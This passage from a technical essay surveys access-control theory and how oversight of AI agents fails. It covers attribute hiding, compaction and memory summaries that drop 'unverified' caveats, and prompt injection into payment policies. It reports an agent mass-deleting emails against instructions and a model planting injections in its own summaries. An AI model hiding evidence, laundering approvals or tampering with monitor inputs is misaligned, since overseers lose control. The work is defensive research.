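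Attributes can also go missing for innocent reasons. A certificate may expire, a network may fail, or a user may prefer not to disclose something private. Crampton and Morisset point out that earlier policy languages were designed on the assumption that failures were of this sort, and so reached a decision anyway where possible. An attacker could exploit this by causing the failure on purpose.

The policy language PTaCL keeps track of missing attributes. A policy contains targets, which are conditions that determine when each part of the policy applies. The result of a target such as `employer = B` is match, no match, or, if the request gives no employer, missing. When the result is missing, PTaCL evaluates the policy both with and without a match and keeps all the resulting decisions. A cautious system then allows the request only if every decision is "allow".

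This is enough to stop attribute hiding if the targets behave well. Let *q* be the full request and *q*′ what remains after someone removes attributes from it. A target *t* is *monotonic* if, for every such *q* and *q*′,

*t*(*q*′) = *t*(*q*) or *t*(*q*′) = missing

Hiding attributes can make the result of a monotonic target unknown but cannot turn a match into a non-match, or the reverse. Crampton and Morisset's Theorem 5 states that if all targets in a policy *p* are monotonic, then

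*p*(*q*) ⊆ *p*(*q*′)

where *p*(*q*) is the set of decisions the policy returns. In other words, less information can only add possible decisions. If the shortened request returns nothing but "allow", the full request would have done so too, and the requester has gained nothing by hiding attributes.

`employer = B` is not monotonic by itself. It matches someone who works for both A and B, but stops matching if only B is removed. It is monotonic if the source of the attributes supplies either every employer or none. Hiding B then means hiding A as well, so the result is "missing", the possible decisions include "deny", and the cautious system refuses access. Crampton and Morisset acknowledge that this assumption may fail when a company has little control over the source.

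Theorem 7 covers sources that can hide individual values. It ranks the three results as missing < no match < match and calls a target *weakly monotonic* if removing attributes never raises its result. Any simple test such as `employer = B` qualifies, but its negation does not. The policy may combine decisions using conjunction with either negation, which swaps "allow" and "deny", or a deny-by-default step, which turns anything undecided into "deny", but not both. If a policy that meets these conditions returns only "allow" for the shortened request, it would also have returned only "allow" for the full one.

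This guarantee considerably limits which policies are possible. Suppose company A wants to allow someone who works only for A and deny someone who works for both A and B. Removing the job at B from the second person's request produces the first person's request, so the theorem implies that no policy within its limits can make both decisions. More generally, if people can hide unfavorable information without hiding anything else, no rule can both respond to that information and be immune to someone hiding it. The company has to give up one of these properties or make the hiding detectable, as an all-or-nothing source does.

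### "Deny if flagged" and "allow only if verified clear"

*Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (Griesmayer and Morisset, 2013) calls a policy *resistant* if adding information to an allowed request never stops it from being allowed. In its example, an organisation has French and Austrian members, and nobody may review a document submitted by someone of their own nationality. For a document submitted by an Austrian, the organisation might deny access to Austrians and allow everyone else, or allow access to French citizens and deny everyone else.

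| Nationality in the request | Deny if Austrian | Allow only if French |
|---|---|---|
| None given | Undecided | Undecided |
| French | Allow | Allow |
| Austrian | Deny | Deny |
| French and Austrian | Deny | Allow |

Under the policy that denies Austrians, a reviewer with both French and Austrian nationality can get access by hiding the Austrian one. This doesn't work under the French-only policy, because hiding a nationality never helps a reviewer get access.

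But even with complete information, the resistant policy lets someone who is both French and Austrian review the document, which the organisation's rule forbids. The policy checks that the reviewer is French, but this does not establish that they are not Austrian. A better rule would require a positive statement, such as `conflict check = clear`, from someone who had seen the reviewer's complete list of nationalities. If the reviewer withheld that statement, the system would refuse access.

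The original deletion rule has the stronger form because it requires `environment = test`. If the company had instead told the program to refuse only when `environment = production`, a new database with no label could be deleted, and an agent could get approval by removing the "production" label. The stronger rule can still fail if a database can have several environment labels. One labelled both "test" and "production" would pass, just as the person with two nationalities does.

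Kubernetes taints are an example of the weaker form, because they keep work away from a node only while they are present. A node that used the 2025 flaw to register again could come back without its taints. But under the restrictions in the original proposal, it could not give itself a label with the reserved prefix, so it could not make itself eligible for a program that required such a label.

Requiring positive evidence gives an agent more reason to forge a "clear", because removing a warning is no longer enough. The requirement therefore helps only if the agent cannot produce the evidence itself. For example, Kubernetes can have an outside service approve the software images that a program uses, and a user can attach a note requesting an emergency override of the service's policy. The note can include a ticket number, but Kubernetes does not validate it. Unless the service looked up the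 ticket to find out whether anyone had approved the emergency, it would be relying on the requester's word.

### Rights that lead to other rights

An agent that cannot change a label may be able to obtain permission to do so. Suppose members of a maintenance group can edit labels, and the company lets its agent manage the group's membership so that the agent can add temporary accounts for backup jobs. The agent can add its own account, relabel the production database as "test", remove its account and request the database's deletion. It has permission for every step. A list of who can edit labels, made before the agent joined the group, would not have included it.

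*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies a general version of this problem. It represents a system as a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the subject's rights over the object in each cell. Commands change the table through basic operations, which add or remove a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. A command can first check that certain rights are present. For instance, a command may let a process give another process the right to read a file only if the first process owns the file.

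The *safety* question is whether any sequence of commands could give an unreliable subject a particular right it should not have. "Protection in Operating Systems" proves that no algorithm can answer this question for every system and starting table. The tables can grow without limit and the commands can make them imitate any computer program, so a general safety checker would have to predict what any program will eventually do, which is impossible.

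Harrison and colleagues did find an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one basic operation, but they admit that these are not very realistic. Even their simplest example, in which a process creates a file and becomes its owner, needs two operations. They also emphasise that their general result does not stop an engineer from proving that a particular system is safe, or rule out algorithms for other useful classes of system.

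One of their examples shows why checking permissions before and after is not enough. A command gives a subject the right to read a file and then immediately revokes that right. The table ends as it began, but the subject temporarily had the right. The agent that leaves the maintenance group after editing a label does the same thing, and only a record of the intermediate steps would show it.

*Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy* (Gupta and Sandhu, 2021) similarly examines which attribute values a user could eventually obtain under a given set of administrative rules. In its model, users can receive attributes directly or inherit them from groups, and groups can inherit them from more junior groups.

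The order of changes can affect which permissions a user ends up with. In one example, an administrator may give a user access to room 1.02 only if the user has graduate status and does not have access to room 2.01. Users can get graduate status only by joining a certain group, which will inherit access to room 2.01 from a junior group. A user can still get into both rooms by joining the group before it inherits that access, obtaining access to room 1.02, and then receiving access to room 2.01 when an administrator updates the junior group. No step breaks a rule, because the restriction on room 2.01 applies only when the administrator grants access to room 1.02.

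Gupta and Sandhu's question is decidable because the model has a finite number of users, groups and attribute values. But they prove that it is PSPACE-complete in general, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. No known algorithm solves every such problem quickly. For some restricted sets of rules, they give fast algorithms that also find the sequence of administrative steps leading to the attributes.

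Such an analysis would be valuable before a company gives an agent any administrative rights, because it could show whether the agent's account can ever become able to edit labels. In ABAC, even the simpler task of finding out who can currently reach an object can take a lot of work. Hu and colleagues' 2014 guide notes that it may require simulating a request from every known subject. Like a causal influence diagram, an analysis also includes only the routes to a label that the people who made it knew about.

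### When values change after the check

In traditional access control, a system checks a request only once, before granting access. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, propose a broader model in which checks can continue during use, and the use itself can change attributes. For example, buying an electronic book can reduce the customer's account balance, which then affects whether the customer can buy another.

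They call attributes that change in this way *mutable*. The deletion company could limit its agent to five deletions a day by storing the number remaining as a mutable attribute, which the enforcement point would reduce after each deletion. The agent's deletions would then change an attribute that later decisions depend on, but this would not be tampering, because the number would still match the deletions made. The agent would be tampering if it raised the number without authority, perhaps by cancelling a completed job so that the program returned the deletion to its allowance.

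Park and Sandhu's model can also require that the requester fulfill an obligation, or that the surrounding system meet certain conditions, before or during access. Because these requirements can apply during access, a company can withdraw permission partway through a task. That would be useful for a long copying job, which could stop if someone marked the data as confidential. It may come too late for a deletion, because stopping does not restore what has already been deleted.

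Access rules can also fail when an attribute changes between a check and the action it permits. Suppose the decision point reads `environment = test` at noon and approves an agent's deletion request. At 12:05, an engineer loads customer records into the database and changes the label to "production". At 12:10, the agent carries out the deletion using the earlier approval, which relied on a label that was correct at noon but is now out of date.

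An agent could also create such a gap deliberately. If the approval identifies the database only by name, the agent could get approval to delete a disused database and then give its name to a live one. The enforcement point would allow the live database to be deleted because its name matches the approval, and neither database would ever have had a false label.

In their 2019 guide, Hu and colleagues suggest that systems refresh attribute values often enough for the decisions that depend on them. They also suggest that administrators not update attributes during an authorisation, and that updates take effect once the enforcement point has finished. Delaying updates prevents the rule from mixing old and new values, but it freezes only the recorded values. If customers' data can still arrive during the freeze, the label may become false. For an irreversible action, the company would need to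 block changes to the database as well, or check again immediately before deletion.

The guide also recommends keeping recent copies of attributes in case their source becomes unavailable. An old value may be better than none when a hospital must open patients' records during a network failure. But if the request is for a deletion that can wait until tomorrow, it is safer to fail closed, which means refusing when a required value is missing, stale or unverifiable.

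Kubernetes handles one version of the gap this way. The scheduler could previously send work to a new node before taints reflecting the node's actual condition had appeared. The central server now marks every new node as not ready and closed to new work from the start, so any delay in updating the information keeps work away from the node instead of letting it in too early.

### Monitors without a written rule

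A learned monitor, such as a neural network that reads an agent's records and decides whether to block an action, can fail in the same ways as the deletion program. It may approve an action because of a false label, miss a danger because a log is incomplete, or give an approval that is out of date by the time the agent uses it. But it may also detect inconsistencies that a fixed rule would ignore. For example, if a database is labeled "test" but its recent queries mention thousands of customer orders, the monitor could flag the label as possibly wrong.

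Crampton and Morisset's theorems do not apply to neural networks, because they depend on the structure of a written policy, such as which targets it contains and how it combines decisions. A neural network has no list of targets. Engineers can examine its parameters, but they cannot tell from them whether hiding a record could turn "block" into "allow".

Engineers can still test for resistance, because the definition depends only on decisions. Griesmayer and Morisset's tool, ATRAP, first looks for a pair of requests in which hiding an attribute wins approval. If it finds none, it tries to prove that the policy is resistant. It does not always succeed, but any counterexample or proof it finds is correct. For a learned monitor, engineers could search for such pairs by removing one record at a time from requests that the monitor blocks and checking whether it then approves them. A request with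 20 records has about a million subsets, so they could not test every subset for many requests. Free text is even harder to test, because there is no fixed list of things an agent could leave out. A search that finds nothing would be encouraging but would not prove that the monitor is resistant.

Engineers also shouldn't want a monitor to pass the test in every case. Suppose a monitor would approve a deletion based on the label and the backup, but blocks it after reading that a customer logged in yesterday. Blocking it is good judgement, but it also means the agent could get approval by hiding the log entry. The conflict in company A's rule therefore applies to learned monitors too, because any monitor that responds to unfavourable evidence gives an agent a reason to hide that evidence.

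A company could limit the problem by applying a written rule before consulting the monitor. Crampton and Morisset's language can require a request to contain certain attributes, whatever their values. The company's rule could similarly require the access log, backup record and ticket to be present, and a trusted source to confirm that each is complete. Engineers could analyse that rule exactly, but they could still only test how the monitor evaluates the records.

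## Approval claims that lose their source in language-model pipelines

The deletion program gets each value from a known place. It checks the ticket system for approval, so text that the agent writes elsewhere has no effect on the result. A language model acting as monitor usually receives the company's policy, the evidence and other agents' claims all as text, and has to infer from the wording which is which. In *SoK*, a survey of security problems in agent systems, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) trace many attacks to this single channel, on which agents confuse instructions, tool outputs and messages from other agents.

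Other models have often rewritten the text before the monitor sees it. One model may summarise a planner's proposal, and another may shorten that summary for storage. Long sessions also go through compaction, in which the software running the agent has a model summarise the earlier part of a conversation that is nearing the maximum length a model can read, then continues from the summary.

Compaction can lose an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works at Meta, instructed an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but not to act until told to. In a post that Simon Willison quotes, Yue explains that the large inbox triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) reports that the agent deleted over two hundred messages. Fortune (2026) reported that Yue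 could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

### Removing the word "unverified"

A summary can also keep a claim while losing the fact that nobody has checked it. Yibo Hu, in *Silence Is Endorsement* (July 2026), calls this verification-status laundering and measures how it affects monitors. (This is not the Hu who led the NIST guides.)

Hu wrote 40 risky actions and 16 safe ones. The risky actions, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard, would be fine with verified authorisation, but a monitor should refuse or escalate them without it. The safe ones are routine, such as restarting a test web server. Each monitor saw every action in four conditions:

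- no claim about authorisation
- "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized"
- "this action is authorized"
- "VERIFIED: this action is authorized"

Nine of the eleven monitors were open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Hu accessed the other two, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, through their providers. For the open-weight models, approval means the average probability of answering "approve" rather than "refuse". For the other two, it is the share of approvals among five sampled answers. The table gives approval of the risky actions for eight of the monitors.

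| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Marking removed | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2% | 88.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
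| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first five monitors approve far more actions when the marking is removed, and they then treat the bare claim almost exactly like a verified one. The other three, along with three more that the table omits, mostly approve the action even when the note states that the claim is unverified. Qwen2.5-3B is the most striking case, approving 4% of the risky actions when nobody mentions authorisation and 99% when somebody asserts it without proof. Losing the marking hardly matters for such a monitor, because it accepts almost any claim of authorisation.

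Even the monitors that respond to the marking may not interpret it correctly. Qwen2.5-14B approves 75% of the risky actions with no claim but only 9% with an unverified one, although an unverified claim is hardly evidence against an action. The marking seems to work partly as a general warning. It also lowers Llama's approval of the safe actions from 70% to 40%, so some of the apparent caution comes from refusing more actions overall.

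The third condition removes the whole phrase "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that", so the monitor sees neither the claim's status nor its source. In a separate test of wording, Hu found that labeling a claim unverified matters more than naming its source. Qwen2.5-14B approved 16% of risky actions when the note called the claim unverified, but 87% when the note called it only "requester-reported".

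Hu also added a supervisor's supposed approval to requests from two existing benchmarks. This raised the average approval rate from 16% to 30% for 754 harmful prompts, and from 53% to 74% for 250 unsafe agent actions. Unsupported claims therefore have an effect beyond Hu's own examples. However, these tests isolate the loss of verification status less well, because the note still named the supervisor as the source.

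### How the status disappears

Hu next examined whether ordinary rewriting removes the marking. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged 60 summaries and 250 shortened memory notes without knowing which model had written each. The status was missing entirely from 10 to 13% of the summaries, mostly those written by the smallest model. Memory notes lost it much more often, in 36% to 90% of cases depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B was among the most reliable summarisers but lost the status most often when shortening memory notes, so the result depends on the task as well as the model.

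In the full pipeline, a small Qwen model summarised the proposer's marked claim, a larger one shortened the summary for memory, and a separate monitor decided whether to approve the request. The approval rate for risky requests rose from 5% to 81% with Llama-3.1-8B as the monitor, from 4% to 67% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0% to 57% with Qwen2.5-14B. The rejection rate for safe requests, which had been between 47% and 100%, fell to zero, so a company that tracked only how many legitimate requests were approved would have seen an improvement.

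The pipeline also changes the length and tone of the notes, so the loss of status does not explain the whole increase. When Hu replaced the small summariser with Llama-3.1-8B, wording about the status survived in 98% of notes instead of 59%, but the two monitors tested still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. Many of these summaries stated the authorisation as the main point and added the caveat at the end, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." Adding a standard "unverified" tag to the end of notes that had lost the status wording lowered approval by 15 to 27 percentage points, but approval remained between 41% and 69%.

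One fix is to tell the monitor that a claim of authorisation counts only if somebody has verified it. This worked for Qwen2.5-14B, which stopped responding to unverified claims and still approved 99% of safe requests with verified authorisation. Given the same instruction, Llama-3.1-8B approved only 2% of those safe requests, and Qwen2.5-1.5B became more sensitive to the loss of the marking. A company could therefore use the instruction after testing it on its own monitor, but could not assume that the result would hold for a different model.

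### Do newer models have the same problem?

The open-weight monitors in Hu's study were small and old by late 2026, and a stronger monitor might check where an approval came from. But the largest effect in the study was in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. In studies of memory, newer models also still lose the source of a claim when they write notes.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of conversations containing the same statement, made by the user in one and coming in the other from a source that should not authorise the later action, such as a third-party report. A model then turned each conversation into memories for later use. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven sets of memory-writing instructions. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some memories gave the statement more authority than its source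 allowed. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it never stored the unauthorised statements.

Averaged over the instructions, the rate was 5% of unauthorised cases for GPT-5.5 and 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents that received memories that had lost their source took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases on average. Newer models therefore reduce the problem in some settings but have not removed it.

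Cerruti and colleagues studied permissions that change over time. In one of their cases, a buyer may spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a supplier, and a later amendment limits this to lunches. A purchasing record then lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". This record doesn't change the permission, but the model maintaining the memory adds refreshments to it. A second model, reading only the memory, then places a $6,000 order for refreshments.

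When seven models each wrote memory as structured records and updated it one step at a time, up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests looked permitted in the records. The two models that acted on these records carried out such requests in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers replaced the faulty memory with a correct one, the models did so in one of 390 trials. The acting models were following their records, so better judgement at that stage would probably not have helped much.

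Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three steps reduced unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3% on average, but required reading up to three times as much text. A stricter filter, which kept a permission only if every source it cited had the power to grant it, cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%. However, it also reduced legitimate actions from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because it deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague.

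### No hostile agent is needed

In these experiments, the risky action can go through without any model aiming for the wrong outcome. This can happen even when the planner honestly reports that its claim is unverified, the summariser tries to be brief, and the monitor follows its instructions.

An agent that writes its own handoff notes can cause the same loss. Suppose the deletion agent writes "the owner has reportedly approved this; I have not checked the ticket", and later shortens it to "owner approved". Whether it did so to save space or to get the deletion through, the monitor would receive the same two words, and dropping the caveats without disclosing it would count as tampering.

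Agents also have an unusually strong incentive to drop the caveat. With Llama-3.1-8B as monitor, dropping it raises the chance of approval from about 5% to 60%, and doing so takes almost no effort because the note gets shorter. Training that rewards finished tasks could therefore teach agents to omit such caveats routinely, although Hu did not test this.

An agent's own log can have a similar effect. When Cerruti and colleagues fed a record of each decision back into the history, the models maintaining the memory created 171 permissions that cited only those log lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. The larger practical effect was on legitimate actions, which fell by 14.3 points relative to the control, while unauthorised actions rose by less than three points.

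Two reported cases come closer to real use. In one, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found that a compaction summary had presented the assistant's own plan as the user's authorisation. In the other, OpenAI found that a model in training had written prompt injections (text intended to redirect a model that reads it) into its own compaction summaries. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) cites both cases and proposes a way to prevent such text from acquiring the user's authority.

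### Admitting only the user's own messages

The proposal concerns programs such as Progent, which limit an agent to what the user's request calls for. A model reads the request and writes a policy listing the permitted tools and arguments, and ordinary software enforces it. Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request, because agents restricted by the first request's policy completed only 7 of 60 later tasks, compared with 41 with new policies.

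Compaction undermines this arrangement because the software inserts the summary as a user message, as it did in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in Claude Code and Codex. A program that takes the latest user message to be the user's words therefore reads the summarising model's words instead. In their example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and one transaction contains text telling the agent to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment, but the summary then lists it as unfinished work, and the only transfer the next policy permits is the one to the attacker.

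The problem persists even when the user has given the right account. In another test, the user supplied the landlord's account number and asked about a notice that gave a different one. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies written from the summary allowed payment to the notice's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When a newer model, GPT-5.5, wrote the policies, the rate was 59%. Policies written from the user's own messages never allowed payment to that account.

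Better summaries cannot fully solve this. Let *p*(real) be the probability that a system reading only text accepts a value from a genuine record, and *p*(forged) the probability that it accepts one from a forgery. Fei and colleagues prove that

*p*(real) − *p*(forged) ≤ *D*

where *D* measures how different the text is in the two cases. (It is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two cases give to any event.) If *D* is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the forgery copies the genuine format and values perfectly, *D* is zero and the system cannot tell them apart at all. This fits the behaviour of the stronger models they tested as summarisers. These models flagged an injected instruction in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they mostly failed to flag a false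 account number that looked like ordinary data.

Fei and colleagues therefore give the agent and the policy writer different inputs. Their gate works in three steps:

1. When a user message arrives, the software attaches a tag computed with a secret key from the exact text, its origin, the session and a running number. Nobody without the key can produce a valid tag for other text.
2. At compaction, a trusted program copies all tagged messages word for word and signs the complete list in order. A model can summarise everything else for the agent.
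3. Before a new policy is written, the gate checks every tag, the signature on the list, and whether the list contains every message tagged so far. It passes only these messages to the policy writer. If any check fails, it fails closed by installing an empty policy, which permits nothing.

The tags stop an attacker from inserting a forged user message, the signed order stops them from repeating an old request, and the count stops them from leaving out a later message such as "cancel that".

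The threat model assumes an outside attacker who knows the defence and controls data that the agent reads. The attacker may also copy, reorder or remove stored records, but cannot reach the keys, the counters or the user's channel. Except with negligible probability, the policy writer then receives either exactly the user's messages, complete and in order, or nothing. The attacker can block the agent but cannot influence the policy. The proof does not assume that the agent's summary is honest, so the guarantee should also hold if the agent deliberately writes a false one, provided the agent cannot reach the keys or the program that packages the messages.

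In 40 attacked episodes without the gate, 18 policies named the attacker's account or address and seven attacks succeeded. With the gate, no policy named the attacker and no attack succeeded while the agent read the summary. A few policies would still have allowed the attacker's action because the user's request had not specified the recipient. The gate also resisted eight attacks designed against it. Its checks took less than half a millisecond per request.

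OpenAI has made a simpler change of the same kind. Since October 2026, Guardian, which reviews Codex's actions, has treated compaction summaries as the assistant's words. When Fei and colleagues rewrote a summary to claim that the user wanted a payment, the version of Guardian from before the change approved 5 of 33 payment calls, and the newer version approved none. They also built their own filter based on this rule. It matched the gate within a single program, but it accepted copied messages that had passed through a file the agent could write to.

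The gate does not establish whether a document is genuine. If the user asks the agent to pay whichever account a notice gives, the limit on text-only systems still applies to the notice. Text the user pastes into a message also counts as the user's. Fei and colleagues tested replayed sessions, not a working product. They have not yet measured reports from sub-agents. In Claude Code, the parent agent writes a sub-agent's first "user" message.

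The deletion company could extend the gate to its ticket system, because the design also allows tags on output from trusted tools. But it would have to decide which ticket fields to tag. The approval status could have a tag, but the description should not if the agent wrote it. Even then, the gate would show only that the manager approved the ticket, not that the database is a test one.

### Authority from the channel

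Before a model acts, it must receive the company's prohibitions as well as the user's permissions. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies whether the prohibitions reach the model, and calls this requirement policy-carriage integrity. Suppose an agent must not delete release files unless a verification succeeds. The software that assembles the model's input could drop this rule to save space, or a summary could soften it to "clean up files when appropriate". The rule could also arrive intact but refer to the wrong files.

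The attacker is again an outsider, such as someone submitting code to a project that an agent maintains. The outsider controls the length, timing and content of some of the text, but not the model, the tools, the access controls or the software that assembles the input. The attack doesn't need to contain any instruction, because enough ordinary text can push the rule out of the input. Long tool outputs can do the same by accident.

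Santos-Grueiro's design, ControlCapsule, takes authority from the channel by which text arrived. A document containing the words "system policy" remains an untrusted document. A classifier may help judge which rules are relevant, but it cannot give any text authority. The design works as follows:

1. The company keeps its rules in a registry outside the conversation. Each rule records who issued it, which actions and objects it covers, and what evidence its conditions require.
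2. Before calling the model, a program selects every rule that might apply to any action available to the agent.
3. It puts these rules into a reserved part of the input, using fixed identifiers instead of phrases such as "this folder". If the whole set does not fit, it fails closed, for example by splitting the task or asking a person.
4. Other text competes only for the remaining space.
5. The model proposes an action in a structured form, and a separate program checks it against the original rules before anything runs.

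If the registry and the selection program are correct, outside text cannot displace or rewrite an applicable rule. To test rule placement, Santos-Grueiro replayed histories from two agent systems, AutoGen and OpenHands, with varying amounts of competing text. Rules in a protected position survived regardless of the amount. Under one AutoGen setting, rules stored as ordinary history survived in 15% of cases when the competing text would have filled half the available space, and in none when it would have filled three quarters.

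The shortage of space was artificial, since the original histories never used more than about 11% of the space available, so the experiment does not show how often deployed agents lose rules. In a separate overload test, a system that repeated the applicable rules continued with an incomplete set in 25 of 48 cases. Adding a check that the whole set fitted made it stop in all 25. ControlCapsule has no measured advantage over this simpler method.

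Losing a rule also did not lead to unsafe conduct in the study's main behavioural test. Five models made no unsafe proposals in 90 runs. Twenty of those runs were designed to remove or damage the rule, and all 20 did. The tool descriptions still contained hints about safe use, which may have helped. Hu's result was different, perhaps because a model that loses a prohibition can still rely on its own caution, while an unmarked approval gives it a reason to set that caution aside.

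ControlCapsule's final check can block only violations that the company has expressed as structured rules, and its threat model excludes compromised tools. It also has the weaknesses of any channel it trusts. For example, a "backup complete" message about an empty folder would still arrive through the right channel. Neither proposal tests Hu's recommendation to store a claim's verification status in a separate field that stays attached to the claim.

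Zhan and colleagues come closest to such a test. They had a model identify the message that supported each memory, used a fixed rule to assign an authority label based on that message's source, and stored the label with the memory. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0%, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. The labels record who made a claim but not whether anyone checked it, and the test assumed that an attacker could not change the memory store. An agent that could edit its own labels could give a claim more authority than its source had.

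## Keeping an overseer's inputs outside the agent's control

The safeguards against lost or forged approvals all depend on something the agent cannot reach, such as a secret key, a registry of rules or a store of labels. Security engineers have worked on keeping such things out of reach since the early 1970s, starting with the program that makes the decision.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. Its panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to take control of the system from inside. Locked doors and protected phone lines do not stop such a user. An AI agent with an account on a company's systems is in much the same position, whatever its motives.

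The panel's solution was a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson sets three requirements for it:

- Every request goes through it, without exception.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A Honeywell computer of the period failed on all of them. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. One could treat the operating system as the reference monitor, but it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

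The size requirement matters because testing alone cannot show that a mechanism is secure. Anderson points out that if a team of hired attackers fails to break in, the system's security is still unknown. The deletion program compares three values with a rule, so it could be small enough to analyse completely. A monitor built on a language model is too large for this because it has billions of parameters.

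A reference monitor protects the decision but not the facts it is based on. Anderson assumes that the system has identified its users correctly and leaves physical security and communications to other measures. In the deletion case, where the decision is *f*(*a*, *x*), the three requirements protect *f* but not the recorded values *x*.

The company therefore needs to apply similar requirements to the overseer's inputs. The agent must not be able to alter an input or the process that produces it. The overseer must fetch each input from its source every time rather than accept a copy from the agent. The programs that produce the inputs must also be few and simple enough for engineers to check.

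### Tracing who can change each input

A company can test an overseer against these requirements as follows:

1. List everything the decision depends on. For the deletion program this includes the three recorded values, but also the rule itself, the table that links database names to databases, and the list of people who may approve tickets.
2. For each item, find every person and program that can change it, and then everything that can influence them. Continue until the trail ends at people or programs that the agent cannot affect.
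3. Wherever the trail leads back to the agent, remove the agent's influence, obtain the fact from an independent source, or stop relying on the input.

Permission settings list the direct writers. To find the indirect ones, an engineer has to ask what each writer reads, who starts it and with what settings, who can change its code, and who can add members to the groups that control it. It also helps to have a tester use the agent's account to try to make each field false. Anderson's warning about hired attackers applies here too, so a tester's failure does not show that the field is safe.

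The table applies the procedure to the deletion request.

| Input | How the agent could influence it | What the company could change |
|---|---|---|
| environment = test | It can edit labels, and it can rename databases, which a nightly script labels by name | Remove both permissions, and also check the network gateway's records for recent customer connections |
| backup = complete | It chooses which folder the backup program copies | Let the backup program find the data from the database's permanent identifier, and have a separate account restore the copy and count the records |
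| ticket = approved | It writes the description that the manager reads | Have the ticket system add the database's size and last customer login from its own queries |
| Database name | It can give an approved name to a live database | Use a permanent identifier in every record |
| The rule | It can propose changes to the program's code | Require approval from an engineer on another team |
| The agent's stated reason | It writes the reason | Ignore it when deciding |

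Removing a permission the agent does not need is usually the simplest remedy. Kubernetes did this when it reserved some label names for administrators. This does not work for the backup, because the company wants the agent to start backups. An independent restoration test is better in that case, because the agent can then make the field read "complete" only by producing a usable copy. The company should also keep the copy where the agent's account cannot delete it, which PocketOS had not done.

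An overseer that stops relying on an input should still keep the condition that uses it. If the company decided that it could not trust tickets and dropped the third condition, the program would approve more deletions than before. Instead, the program would have to refuse requests that meet the other conditions or send them to a person who checks the facts directly.

A reliable source can also supply evidence that no longer applies. Suppose the separate account restores Monday's backup successfully, and customers place new orders on Tuesday. The test result is genuine, but it does not cover the new orders. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes valid evidence from evidence that applies to the current situation, and numbers each version of an agent's authority. In one example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under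 version 41. While the order waits in a queue, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and creates version 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the enforcement point rejects it because its version is out of date, even though nobody has edited any policy.

The deletion company could similarly give each database a version number that increases whenever its data, label or ticket changes, and reject any approval with an old number. The company would then have to trace that input too, because an agent that could reset the number could make an old approval valid again. Shajari tested the idea only in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker.

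After these changes the agent can still change the records, but ideally only by changing the facts behind them.

### Labels that follow the data

Nobody can trace by hand every file and web page an agent reads, or every note it writes, during a long session. Integrity labels, which record the trust level the system assigns to the source of a piece of data, automate part of this work.

Kenneth Biba, an American computer scientist, set out rules for such labels in the 1970s. Under the strict rule, a program may not read data less trusted than itself or write to data more trusted than itself. A looser version lets a program read anything, but lowers the program's own level to the lowest level it has read. Everything it writes afterwards gets that level:

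label(output) = min(labels of everything read so far)

Suppose the deletion company gives its ticket system level 2, its internal wiki level 1 and outside email level 0. The agent reads a ticket and then an email claiming that the owner has approved a deletion. If it writes "owner approved" in its notes, the note gets level 0. A second agent may copy the note into a project record and a third may summarise that record, but the claim stays at level 0, so a program that requires level 2 will refuse it. The system stores the label separately from the text, so a summariser can't remove it the way it could drop the word "unverified".

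Because levels only go down, once the agent has read one email, even a ticket number it copies correctly gets level 0. Agents constantly read outside text, so a strict system would soon refuse most of their work.

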